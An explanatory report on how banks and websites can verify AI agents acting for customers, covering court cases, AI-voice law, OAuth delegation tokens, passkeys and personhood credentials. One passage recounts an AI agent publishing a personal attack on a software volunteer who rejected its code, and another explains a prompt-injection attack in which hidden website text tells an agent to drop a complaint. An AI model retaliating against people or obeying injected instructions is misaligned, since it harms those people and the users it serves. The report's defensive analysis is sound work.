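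How the Assistant works mattered a great deal to this conclusion. It takes screenshots of the browser on the user's own machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the browser to carry out. Perplexity's servers therefore don't communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company's own systems had sent messages on Facebook. They left open that the result could be different for an agent with more autonomy, or for one that contacts a site directly from its maker's servers. An agent that runs in the cloud with the customer's stored password is closer to the second of these.

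The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a customer, and had raised security concerns that did not persuade the judges. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 10, the court refused Amazon's request for a rehearing by a larger panel.

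The August ruling concerned only the temporary order and only the hacking laws, so Amazon can still argue that agents breach its terms of use. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Since the ruling depended on how Comet's traffic reaches Amazon, new findings of fact could also affect the hacking claims.

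Amazon had begun to block Muse, Meta's assistant, the evening before. Users saw a notice that access by an unauthorized AI agent violated Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and seems to store customers' credentials. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service, and has described a system in which Muse uses passwords without seeing them.

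The block shows that a large website can recognize at least one popular agent that doesn't announce itself, but we can't tell from it how many human shoppers Amazon blocks by mistake or how many agents it misses. Amazon also has interests beyond security, and complained that agents bypass the personalized recommendations on its pages, which is a loss to Amazon whether or not the customer minds.

### What the law asks of an AI caller

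The main US ruling on AI voices in phone calls came on February 8, 2024, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law against unwanted automated calls. Weeks earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in a primary. The FCC later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

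The FCC's ruling brought AI voices under existing rules. Callers who use an AI voice generally need the prior consent of the person they call, and the message must identify whoever is responsible for the call. Telemarketers must also offer a way to opt out. The ruling did not create a general requirement to disclose that the voice is artificial, but the FCC proposed one separately in August 2024.

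Congress wrote the law for companies that call consumers, so it fits less well when a consumer's agent calls a company. Its limits on artificial voices mainly protect homes and mobile phones. A bank that publishes a customer service number invites calls from customers, but whether it has also agreed to calls from their software is less clear. The Grok Bot terms leave that question to the customer, who may call only people who have agreed to hear from them.

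Still, the duty to identify the responsible party requires callers to disclose roughly what a bank needs to know, which is whom they are calling for. A truthful answer would be as useful from a machine as from a human assistant. A bank that hears "I am calling for Ana" can look up Ana's account, but must still check whether the statement is true.

European law focuses on whether the caller is a machine. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the start of the interaction. The rule makes an exception where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, but it would not be obvious with a convincing voice clone. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is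 higher.

As worded, the duty protects the bank employee who answers the phone as well as a customer who calls a bank's chatbot. It doesn't cover calls that another machine answers, because there is no person to inform. Such calls are becoming realistic, since many companies already use AI agents on their customer service lines.

Article 50 also requires providers of software that generates synthetic audio to mark the output in a form that machines can detect, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The marking duty is limited by the problems with watermarks described earlier, since watermarks often don't survive a call and don't show whether the audio was used with permission.

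### Why disclosure sorts only the honest

A criminal trying to steal from Ana's account has no reason to obey a disclosure rule. In the earlier example of 1,000 calls in customers' voices, 900 come from customers, 80 from authorized agents and 20 from criminals with clones. If every authorized agent announces itself and no criminal does, the bank can set aside the 80 announced calls, but the other 920 still include all 20 from criminals. Criminals make 2.2% of those remaining calls, barely more than the 2% they make of all calls.

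Disclosure makes a detector more useful, because a synthetic voice that poses as a human is more suspicious once honest agents have announced themselves. A perfect detector would then flag only the 20 criminals, instead of flagging 80 honest agents as well. The gain is smaller with the weaker detector from the example of one million calls, whose error rates were 13.37%. About one in eight flagged callers would be a criminal, compared with one in 12 without disclosure. A detector would still wrongly flag a customer who types her words into a speech program, unless the bank knew about her.

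A criminal's call can also announce "I am Ana's virtual assistant," which complies with the rule about machines and is false only about who sent the call. If all 20 criminals do this, the bank again has 100 synthetic calls that it can't tell apart.

How companies treat agents that announce themselves also affects whether agents do so. If a bank refuses every declared agent, Ana gets better service from one that stays silent and logs in with her password. Suppose half of the 80 authorized agents go silent for this reason. A perfect detector would then flag 60 undeclared synthetic calls, and only a third would come from criminals. Amazon wants agents to operate openly and also wants the right to turn them away, and Perplexity had an obvious reason to resist giving it both. Agents are more likely to follow a disclosure rule if they can still get something done after declaring themselves. For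 that, the bank needs a way to check whom an agent serves and what that person allows.

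## Protocol designs: how an AI agent can prove who sent it

If Ana gives her agent her bank password and it pays a bill, the bank's log will show that Ana logged in and paid. If she later denies making a payment, nobody can work out from the log whether she, her agent or a thief made it.

The password also gives the agent all of Ana's rights. She can tell it to pay only the electricity bill, but the bank doesn't know about that limit, so it can't enforce it. To revoke the agent's access, she has to change the password, which also locks out any other program that uses it.

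*Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the person who runs it. The bank could then identify both Ana and the agent, and restrict the agent without restricting her.

### Impersonation and delegation

OAuth is an existing standard that lets websites share access without sharing a password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a calendar service that reads a traveler's itinerary from an airline. The traveler logs in with the airline and approves the access. The airline's authorization server then gives the calendar service an access token, a string of characters that the service sends with each request. The token can allow the service to read bookings but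 not change them, and it can expire.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues that extends OAuth, distinguishes two ways for one party to act for another: impersonation and delegation. In impersonation, the agent receives some or all of Ana's rights, and a service that accepts its token sees only Ana. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service sees that the agent is acting for Ana.

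The kind of token the bank gets depends on what the authorization server receives and chooses to issue. A "subject token" represents Ana, and an optional "actor token" represents the agent. If the server receives just the subject token, it can issue only an impersonation token, whose "sub" field contains Ana's identifier. If it also receives an actor token, it can add an "act" field containing the agent's identifier.

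| What the agent uses | Whom the bank sees | Can the bank enforce Ana's limits? | How Ana dismisses the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her password | Ana | No | She changes the password |
| An impersonation token | Ana | Yes, if the token contains them | She cancels the token or lets it expire |
| A delegation token | Ana and the agent | Yes, if the token contains them | She cancels the token or lets it expire, or the bank blocks that agent |

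An impersonation token is therefore much safer than a password, because it can be limited in scope and expire quickly. But the bank still can't tell from its log whether Ana or her agent took an action.

The standard also covers agents that pass work on. If Ana's agent hands a job to a specialist agent, the new token can list the specialist as the current actor and Ana's agent, nested inside, as an earlier one. A service must base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors only as a record.

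Jones and colleagues leave open whom a bank should trust to issue these tokens and how to protect them from theft. The simplest kind, a bearer token, works for anyone who holds it. To prevent this, NIST points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties the token to a secret key. The agent must sign each request with that key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

### Tokens for the user, the agent and the permission

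South and colleagues built their scheme on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the addition to OAuth behind buttons such as "log in with Google". They want a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the specific action. The scheme has four steps.

1. Ana logs in to an OpenID provider, a company that vouches for her identity, and receives an ID token, as in any ordinary login.
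2. She registers her agent with the provider, or the agent's maker does so for her. The agent gets its own ID token with a unique identifier. This token can also describe the agent's abilities and known limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token. It contains references to the other two tokens, what the agent may do, when the permission ends and where a service can check whether she has withdrawn it.
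4. The agent presents the tokens to the bank, which verifies them with the provider and compares the request with the limits.

The delegation token can also include an address where the bank records what the agent did. Ana could then look up each action, and an investigator could trace it to her permission and to one particular agent.

The three things the service verifies are not equally certain. The agent's ID token shows that the sender controls the agent's key, but a human with that key would pass too. This matters little as long as the bank can verify the permission.

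### From plain words to enforceable rules

Ana will probably give her permission in a sentence, such as "The gym charged me twice, so get the second payment back, but don't do anything else." But the bank's software needs a rule it can apply without interpretation.

Structured permission languages express such rules. They work well for resources, such as files or accounts, because a system can list each one and mark it open or closed. They work less well for tasks, which are harder to break into a fixed set of operations. The rules can also become long and often suit only one system. Plain language is easier for Ana and can express subtler conditions, but a language model may misread it. South and colleagues conclude that plain language is too unreliable to enforce permissions by itself.

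One proposal combines plain-language instructions with structured rules. A language model turns the user's sentence into a rule, the user reviews and corrects it, and ordinary software enforces it. In the proposal's example, a user lets an agent work on one project's files but keeps it out of the financial folders. The model has to identify the financial folders, and the user has to catch any it misses.

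Ana's sentence has similar gaps. "Get the second payment back" could cover accepting gym credit instead of money, or canceling her membership to force a refund. The model has to choose an interpretation, and only Ana can tell whether it chose correctly. South and colleagues leave tests of how reliably models translate instructions like hers to future work, so the most uncertain step in the scheme happens before any cryptography is used.

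### Ana's credential

Suppose Ana's gym charged her $85 twice. She lets her agent dispute the second charge, for up to $100 and only today. The table shows what a delegation credential for this task could contain. The names in the last column come from existing OAuth and token standards.

| Content | Value | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants the permission | Ana, who signs the credential | iss |
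| For whom the agent acts | Ana's customer identifier | sub |
| Who acts | The agent's identifier | act |
| Which key the agent must use | The agent's public key | cnf |
| Who may accept the credential | Ana's bank | aud |
| When it is valid | Today from 9:00 to 18:00 | nbf, exp |
| What the agent may do | Open one dispute, about the second gym charge, for at most $100 | authorization_details |
| Where to check for withdrawal | An address at Ana's provider | Depends on the system |

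OAuth's older field for stating limits, "scope", is a list of words such as "email" or "profile". It could allow "disputes" in general, but it is a clumsy way to specify a single charge and amount. The "authorization_details" field comes from a newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, which NIST lists among the remedies for overly broad access.

When the agent sends its request, the bank makes these checks:

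1. Ana's signature is valid, and her provider confirms her identity and the agent's registration.
2. The credential is meant for this bank, and the current time is within the permitted hours.
3. The agent can sign a new random number with its secret key, which a thief with a copy of the credential could not do.
4. Ana has not withdrawn the permission.
5. The request is for a dispute about the right charge, for no more than $100, and nobody has used the credential before.

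If everything is in order, the bank opens the dispute and logs both Ana and the agent.

If the agent asks the bank to transfer $500 to an outside account, the bank refuses because the credential doesn't allow transfers, even though the signature, the hours and the key are still valid. The bank doesn't need to find out whether a criminal has taken over the agent or whether the agent has misunderstood its task. If Ana wants the transfer, the agent can ask her for a new credential.

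This check distinguishes an agent acting within its permission from the same agent exceeding it, even if the voice, phone number and software are the same. But it works only if the agent has no other way to access the account. If Ana has also given it her password, it can log in as her and make the transfer.

### What a valid credential leaves open

The bank checks the request against the credential, not against Ana's wishes. Her agent could dispute the right charge but falsely state that she never joined the gym. Ana could also have approved a rule that identified the wrong charge, and the bank would then correctly follow that rule.

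Other people can also mislead an agent. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. If the gym's website contains hidden text telling agents to accept a voucher and drop the complaint, Ana's agent may obey. The bank's credential can't prevent this, because the agent accepts the voucher on the gym's site, but it does limit what a misled agent can do at the bank. The agent could empty Ana's account if it had her password, but with the credential it can at worst open one unjustified dispute over $100. South and colleagues rely on structured permissions for this reason.

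That protection weakens as permissions become broader. If Ana lets an agent spend up to $200 a week on groceries for a year, a misled agent could waste $10,400 without ever exceeding its limit. She could approve each order instead, but then she might stop reading the requests, a problem South and colleagues call prompt fatigue. NIST compares it with attacks in which criminals send login requests to a person's phone until the person approves one. In 2022, Uber reported that an attacker who had a contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in until the contractor accepted a request. One possible remedy is for the user to approve a whole plan in advance, so that the agent asks again only if it needs to depart from it.

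A criminal could also persuade Ana to sign a credential for the criminal's own agent, perhaps by presenting the agent as a tool for recovering lost money. Every check would succeed, because Ana did sign the credential. The bank can make this harder with its own limits, for example by refusing any credential that allows transfers to new payees.

Credentials stop criminals from posing as Ana's virtual assistant on a call, which disclosure rules can't do. If the bank asks every agent for a credential, criminals won't have one to show unless they have deceived a customer into signing it. They can still pose as the customers themselves, so the bank also needs a way to check callers who don't say they are agents.

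### Withdrawing permission

An agent may keep using a permission after Ana has withdrawn it, and the simplest protection is to give credentials a short lifetime. If the bank relies on expiry alone and credentials last an hour, a permission that Ana withdraws at a random moment remains usable for another 30 minutes on average. In one of Jones and colleagues' examples, the token lasts 60 seconds, which would cut the average to 30 seconds. But an agent that works for several hours would have to keep obtaining new tokens.

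The bank can instead ask Ana's provider before each action whether the agent's permission has been withdrawn, but the provider then learns when and where her agent is active. South and colleagues discuss an alternative format, verifiable credentials, which the bank can check without always going through one provider. The agent can also reveal only the facts the bank needs. This format would need more work to match OpenID Connect's existing methods for withdrawing permission.

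Withdrawal is harder when agents pass permissions on to other agents. Some token formats let an agent create a narrower copy for a helper without contacting the issuer. If Ana then dismisses her main agent, the helper's copy may keep working. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, the organization behind OpenID Connect, calls this problem largely unsolved. It describes a system in which companies notify each other of withdrawals almost immediately, but this helps only if every company involved takes part. Ana's gym dispute is an easy case because only her bank has to know about the withdrawal.

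### Why a phone call can't carry a credential

An ordinary phone call transmits sound and a calling number, and it has no place for a delegation credential. US phone companies do sign some call information under STIR/SHAKEN, a system meant to stop callers from displaying false numbers. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), which proposes tightening the system, the company that puts a call onto the network attaches a signed record containing the calling number, its own name and a grade. The company that delivers the call verifies the signature.

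An A means the signing company knows its customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but has not confirmed that right. A C means it can vouch for neither. The grades do not show who is speaking or what the account holder permits. In an earlier proposal, from October 2025, the FCC acknowledged that call authentication "often does not let them know who is calling".

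Even a correct A doesn't show whether a call came from Ana or from an agent calling from her own number, which Grok Bot can now do. The grade is also sometimes wrong. The American Bankers Association told the FCC that its research found phone companies do not currently verify a caller's right to a number before giving an A. Lingo Telecom, which carried the New Hampshire calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice, gave a customer's calls an A because the customer had vouched for its own right to the numbers.

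The system also works only on internet-based phone networks, so a call that passes through older equipment can lose its signature. Convo, a company that relays calls for deaf people, worries that its users' calls may get a C and that phone companies may then block them or label them as spam. A bank that relied on the grades could therefore turn away some of the customers who most need help with calls.

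The FCC is considering wider use of delegate certificates, which let the company that assigned a phone number confirm that another party may use it. These certificates delegate use of the phone number but not of the bank account. Phone companies could in principle add a reference to Ana's credential to the signed record, but every network on the route would have to preserve it, and the bank's call center would need software to read it.

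### Confirming in the app or moving to a data interface

A bank can get around the telephone's limits by asking Ana directly. While the agent is on the line, the employee enters the request, and the bank's app shows Ana a message such as "Dispute the second gym charge of $85?" An OpenID standard, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, describes this kind of exchange, in which a request goes to the user's device separately from the conversation that prompted it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends it for agents that need approval hours or days after the user gave the original instructions.

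If the message said only "Approve request?", a criminal could phone the bank while Ana was expecting a message about the gym, and she might approve the criminal's transfer. Since 2019, European payment rules have addressed this by requiring banks to show the customer the amount and payee for most online payments. The approval is valid only for that amount and payee.

Confirmation in the app works with any agent, or with a human assistant, and the bank doesn't have to judge the voice. But Ana has to be available and read the message. An agent that controls her phone could press the button itself, so the bank still needs a check that she is present.

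The agent could also bypass the phone network and send its request and credential through a data interface, which lets programs exchange structured messages with the bank. The bank's software can then make all the checks in the gym example while Ana is asleep.

| | Confirmation in the bank's app | Credential through a data interface |
|---|---|---|
| How the bank learns of the permission | Ana approves the request during the call | The agent presents what Ana signed earlier |
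| Does Ana have to be available? | Yes | No |
| Does the bank learn which agent is acting? | No | Yes |
| What has to change | The bank's app and call center | The bank's systems, the agent and Ana's identity provider |
| Main weakness | Ana may approve without reading | The permission may be broader than she intended |

A data interface isn't much use for conversations that don't fit into fixed fields. Grok Bot's 25-minute negotiation with Comcast included offers that the user couldn't have listed in advance. People also have agents make phone calls because many companies offer no other channel that an agent can use.

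The agent could present its credential through the data interface, receive a six-digit code and enter it on the phone keypad, so the employee knows which credential belongs to the call. The bank should tie each code to one account. If 2,000 codes are active and the bank accepts any of them, a criminal who tries three random codes has a 0.6% chance of success. If only the code for Ana's account works, the chance is three in a million.

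For an occasional payment or dispute, confirmation in the app is probably better than credentials for now, because the bank can introduce it without waiting for agent makers or identity providers. Credentials become more useful as agents do more small tasks, because approving thirty messages a day would be tedious.

### Standards and their use in 2026

Most of the technical parts already exist, but companies don't yet combine them in the same way. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* finds that current methods work well when a single organization controls the login system and the tools an agent uses, but have significant gaps when an agent crosses between organizations, as Ana's does when it connects from its maker's servers to her bank.

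In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposal by one engineer, McGuinness (2026) points out that no specification defines a consistent way to use the existing "act" field across the different kinds of OAuth token. Two companies could therefore both support delegation and still fail to understand each other's tokens.

The US government's work has started with agents inside organizations. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to tie it to a human's approval. They listed OAuth and OpenID Connect among the standards to consider. But the project's first stage leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, and a bank would likely see Ana's agent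 as one of those.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference announcement, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The NCCoE now summarizes them on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and still invites comments. NIST says the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is in the early phases of its work on agents that belong to consumers. NIST also warns that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is just as easy.

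Some agents already sign the requests they send to websites. A 2024 internet standard lets an agent's operator attach a signature to each request and publish the matching key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has done this since its launch in July 2025, and engineers at several companies are developing a common format called Web Bot Auth. A website can then be confident that a request comes from OpenAI's agent, which a user-agent string can't prove. But the signature identifies the operator, not the user, and it doesn't show what the user has allowed the agent to do.

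A signature also makes it easier for a website to refuse the agent. Neither a signature nor Ana's credential requires a service to accept the agent, as Amazon's dispute with Perplexity showed. South and colleagues hope instead that sites that now block all bots will admit agents that act for a verified person. European payment law already has a similar rule for banks, which must let licensed payment companies start payments for customers who have agreed. An agent's maker has no such right without a license.

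Payment networks have gone furthest, probably because they already have rules about who pays when something goes wrong. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, shoppers sign "mandates". A shopper who is present signs for an exact basket of goods, and one who will be absent signs conditions such as a maximum price. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced a month later, uses signed web requests to show a shop that an agent is approved. Mastercard has Agent Pay, a platform for purchases by agents, and Verifiable Intent, a framework for recording what the customer authorized.

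EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, plans a shared record of this kind. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo's proposed Intent Services would let the parties to a payment register and look up what the customer authorized, before, during and after the transaction. This is close to what Ana's bank needs, but it covers card payments, not a change of address or a phone call about a loan. Many consumers are also wary of letting agents pay. In the same report, 56% would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize payments.

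It is unclear whether these schemes will merge. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar argues that the industry is converging on open standards, though he has an interest in that outcome because he leads the FIDO Alliance, which develops them. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win and advises shops not to wait for one. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports an effort to make rival schemes work together. Until the schemes merge or work together, a bank that accepts customers' agents may have to support several kinds of credential, and Ana can't assume that her bank will recognize the one her agent carries.

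## Protocol designs: how a service can check that a person is present or responsible

If a thief picks up Ana's unlocked phone and signs a delegation credential in her name, the credential will pass all of the bank's checks. The bank therefore sometimes needs a presence check, which gives evidence that Ana herself is taking part. Other services need less. A ticket website that has no record of Ana may not need her to be present when her agent buys a seat, as long as a real person is responsible for the agent and can't send a thousand more like it.

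World Foundation's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a comment to US financial regulators from the nonprofit linked to the identity network World, distinguishes "human presence" from "human continuity". Presence means that a live human is taking part now, and continuity means that this is the same human the service identified earlier. If Ana's son calls the bank on her phone, a human is present, but not the one the bank identified. If her AI agent calls while she sleeps, no human is present, though she may still be responsible for what the agent does.

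### Why NIST rules out voice

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) revised NIST's rules on how people sign in to US government services. Its chapter on sign-in methods, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, bans what would be the easiest presence check on a phone call, recognizing the caller's voice: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." A biometric is a trait of the body or behavior by which software recognizes a person. The ban appears among the rules on detecting fakes presented to a sensor, so voice cloning is probably the reason. The guidelines bind federal agencies but not private banks.

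NIST still accepts other biometrics, such as fingerprints and faces, but only together with a physical device. Users must also have an alternative that needs no biometric. The software must wrongly match no more than one impostor in 10,000. That limit applies to impostors who make no effort to imitate the customer, so a voice system could meet it and still accept a good clone of the customer's voice.

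### What a passkey proves

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of matching keys. Ana's phone creates the pair when she registers with the bank, keeps the private key and gives the bank the public one. The bank can use the public key to verify what the private key has signed, but nobody can work out one from the other, so a thief who copies the bank's records can't sign in with them. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026) and Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, describe how the phone and the website then work together:

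1. The bank sends a challenge, which is a new random number.
2. The browser checks which website sent it and looks for a passkey made for that website.
3. The phone asks Ana for a fingerprint, her face or a PIN, and checks it locally. The bank never receives it.
4. The phone signs the challenge with the private key and adds two markers, one for whether somebody responded to the prompt and one for whether the local check succeeded.
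5. The bank verifies the signature, the challenge and the markers.

A recording of an earlier login is useless because the challenge has changed. A fake website can't obtain a usable signature either, because Ana's phone has no passkey for its address. An attacker could reuse a password obtained in either way.

A valid signature proves that somebody passed the local check on a device that holds the key. That person is probably Ana, but the bank has to rely on her phone's check. If her husband has also registered his fingerprint, the bank can't tell his approval from hers. NIST accepts a four-digit PIN and allows at most ten wrong tries in a row, so a thief who guesses at random has a 0.1% chance of guessing it, but a thief who has watched her type it can enter it on the first try.

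Services such as iCloud Keychain also copy most passkeys to all of a user's devices. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) points out that a passkey tied to one device is lost with that device, while a copied one makes the user dependent on Apple, Google or another platform. Older phones may support neither kind. NIST's strictest security level excludes keys that can be copied.

A passkey also can't identify the voice on the line. If Ana uses one to confirm a request in the bank's app, the caller could be Ana, her agent, or a criminal who has phoned her on another line, posed as the bank's security team and asked her to approve "a test". Passkeys protect against fake websites, but this prompt comes from the real bank, so the prompt still has to show the payee and amount. The bank can compute the challenge from those details, which ties the signature to that one payment.

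Ganesan notes that passkeys need a human gesture every time, so an autonomous agent can't use them. Software can't put a finger on a sensor, but an agent that controls the screen might be able to type a PIN if it knows the number and the phone allows it. NIST warns that a phone's camera can capture the owner's face while they are doing something else, so it also requires a deliberate act, such as tapping a button. If that button is on the screen, an agent could tap it while the owner is looking at the phone, so a fingerprint sensor or a physical button is safer.

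### Callbacks, codes, code words and branches

Some customers don't have a suitable phone, and some situations have no app. The table compares passkeys with older checks, assuming that Ana's agent, or a criminal's, can operate her phone.

| Check | Main cost | Who may be unable to use it | Could the agent pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey with a fingerprint | Building it into the bank's app | People with an old phone or none | Not without Ana's finger |
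| Calling back the number on file | Several minutes of staff time | People with poor coverage, or who can't use a voice call | Yes, if it can answer calls |
| Code sent to a second device | Seconds of the caller's time | People with only one device | Only if it can also read the second device |
| Agreed code word | Almost nothing | People who forget it | Yes, if it has ever seen or heard the word |
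| One-time codes on a paper card | Printing and mailing | People who can't see or handle the card | Only if Ana has photographed or shared the codes |
| Appearing in person | Travel, waiting and branch staff | People who live far away or can't leave home | No |

In a callback, the bank hangs up and dials the number in its records, which cuts off a caller who faked Ana's number. At three minutes each, calling back a million callers would take 50,000 hours, and calling back only the riskiest 1% would take 500. A criminal can still receive the callback by persuading the phone company to move Ana's number to another SIM card. NIST therefore classifies codes sent over the phone network as "restricted", the only method with that label. An organization that uses them must offer an alternative and should look for warning signs such as a recent SIM change. Ana's agent may also answer the callback,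 and the employee would then have only its voice to judge by.

A callback also depends on the number on file being Ana's. DiResta, in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, describes how scammers took over other people's accounts by asking Meta's AI chatbot to add the scammers' email addresses and then resetting the passwords. Under NIST's rules, a new phone number is a new means of signing in, so adding one needs the same care as issuing a passkey.

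Codes sent to a second device must have at least six digits, expire within ten minutes and work only once. NIST allows at most 100 wrong tries in a row, so a guesser has a one in 10,000 chance of success. The user has to copy the code from one channel to the other. NIST used to accept a prompt that showed a number on each device and asked the user to approve if they matched, but this was vulnerable to the fatigue attacks described earlier. Typing a code makes those attacks harder, although a criminal on the phone with Ana can still ask her to read it out.

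The rules allow both channels to end on the same device, as long as no information passes between them without the user's participation. An agent that can read Ana's messages and speak on her calls breaks this condition. Ana could receive the codes on a device her agent can't reach, or read them from a paper card mailed by the bank.

Code words suit families better than banks. If Ana's mother gets a call in Ana's voice begging for money, she can ask for a word they agreed on. This works on any phone, however good the clone is. But a code word is a password, and NIST does not consider passwords resistant to replay or phishing. A criminal could first phone Ana in her mother's cloned voice and ask for the word. If the family agreed on it in a group chat, an agent that reads Ana's messages can find it there. Ana's mother could instead ask about something recent. A question like this exposed the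 fake Ferrari chief executive, and it can change each time, but an agent with access to Ana's email might answer it.

An AI agent can't walk into a branch, but it could hire someone to go. DiResta describes a website where agents pay people to do physical tasks. The person hired would still have to pass for Ana in front of a clerk who has her photograph. Even if Ana comes herself, that doesn't show she is acting freely, because a fraudster may have sent her.

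Remote substitutes, such as a selfie with a driver's license, are cheaper, but AI can fake them and they also exclude some people. *APA Comments*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the American Civil Liberties Union, reports that during the pandemic US state agencies required applicants for unemployment benefits to upload documents and selfies or wait for hours online.

### Personhood credentials

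None of these checks helps a service that doesn't know its users and only wants to be sure that they are people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that shows only that its holder is a real person. It relies on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or forge modern cryptographic signatures.

An issuer, such as a government or a company, gives each eligible person at most one credential. It could, for example, give one to everyone with a tax number. The issuer has to check whether the person already has one, and the credential must expire or require its holder to verify themselves again from time to time.

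The holder then uses the credential under a different pseudonym at each service. In a common construction, Ana's phone stores a secret number and combines it with the service's name to compute a code. The same secret and name always give the same code, so a forum would notice if she tried to open a second account. Her code for a dating site would be unrelated, so the two sites can't discover that they share a user. Her phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the code comes from a valid credential without revealing which one. Adler and colleagues require this privacy to hold even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

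The limit applies per issuer, so a service that accepts credentials from five issuers may let one person open five accounts. That is still a large improvement for a website where one person can now run thousands of accounts.

DiResta, a main author of the 2024 proposal, describes an AI agent called MJ Rathbun that published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer on a software project, after he rejected its code. Shambaugh complained that it was impossible to find out whose computer the agent was running on. If the project had required a personhood credential, it could have banned the operator and recognized the same pseudonym behind their next agent. But the credential would not have revealed the operator's name, because it is designed to hide it. Someone who wants compensation for harm done by an agent needs to identify a person, as a bank can when it knows which customer signed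 a delegation credential.

### World ID and its agents

The best-known issuer is World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. A person looks into a device called an orb, which photographs the eyes and face, computes a code from the irises and checks that nobody has registered that code before. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes the company as saying that the orb then sends the encrypted images to the person's phone and deletes its own copies. World also offers weaker checks that use a selfie or an official identity document, and each service decides which level it requires.

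About 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID by April 2026, according to the company figure in Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Roughly 1.1 million of them were in North America. Even if they all lived in the United States, fewer than one resident in 300 would have a World ID, so a bank there couldn't require one. The company originally aimed for a billion people, according to *Точна причина невідома* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that relays a Business Insider report on layoffs at World's developer.

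Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that Zoom, Bain Capital and VanEck adopted World ID in October 2026. Participants in a Zoom call can use an app to compare their phone camera's view with the encrypted record from the orb, and a blue badge then appears beside them. Bain Capital and VanEck will keep orbs in their offices to enroll employees. In the same month, World began offering banks a package of live-person checks, credentials and agent verification, according to Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*.

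The number of credentials a company has issued doesn't show how many people it has verified. DiResta reports that Humanity Protocol, a rival issuer, had issued about nine million IDs, but its founder admitted in leaked audio from 2025 that the company had verified only about one million of the holders as human.

In March 2026, World released AgentKit, which lets a verified person delegate their World ID to AI agents (Snow 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). It works with x402, a protocol that agents use to make payments (The Defiant, *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*). World has since widened access, and Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans behind* describes how a website can confirm that a unique human is behind an agent. A shop could then limit each person to four tickets, however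 many agents they send. Ana's bank would learn that a person is behind the agent, but not whether that person is Ana or what she allows the agent to do.

### Lending or selling a credential

A person can hand a personhood credential to a machine, or to someone who runs machines. AgentKit officially supports this, and a black market existed before it. CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* reports that in 2023 buyers in China were getting iris scans from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30. World, then called Worldcoin, replied that the main problem was people selling verified World IDs. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* repeats an allegation that speculators had persuaded people in Cambodia and Kenya to sign up and then sell their IDs.

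A price of $30 still deters some abuse. A spammer who needs 10,000 accounts would pay $300,000, probably more than the accounts would earn. But a criminal who wants to empty Ana's account needs only one credential, and $30 is little to pay for a theft of several thousand dollars. Personhood credentials therefore help against fraud that needs many identities but do little to stop a single well-prepared impersonation.

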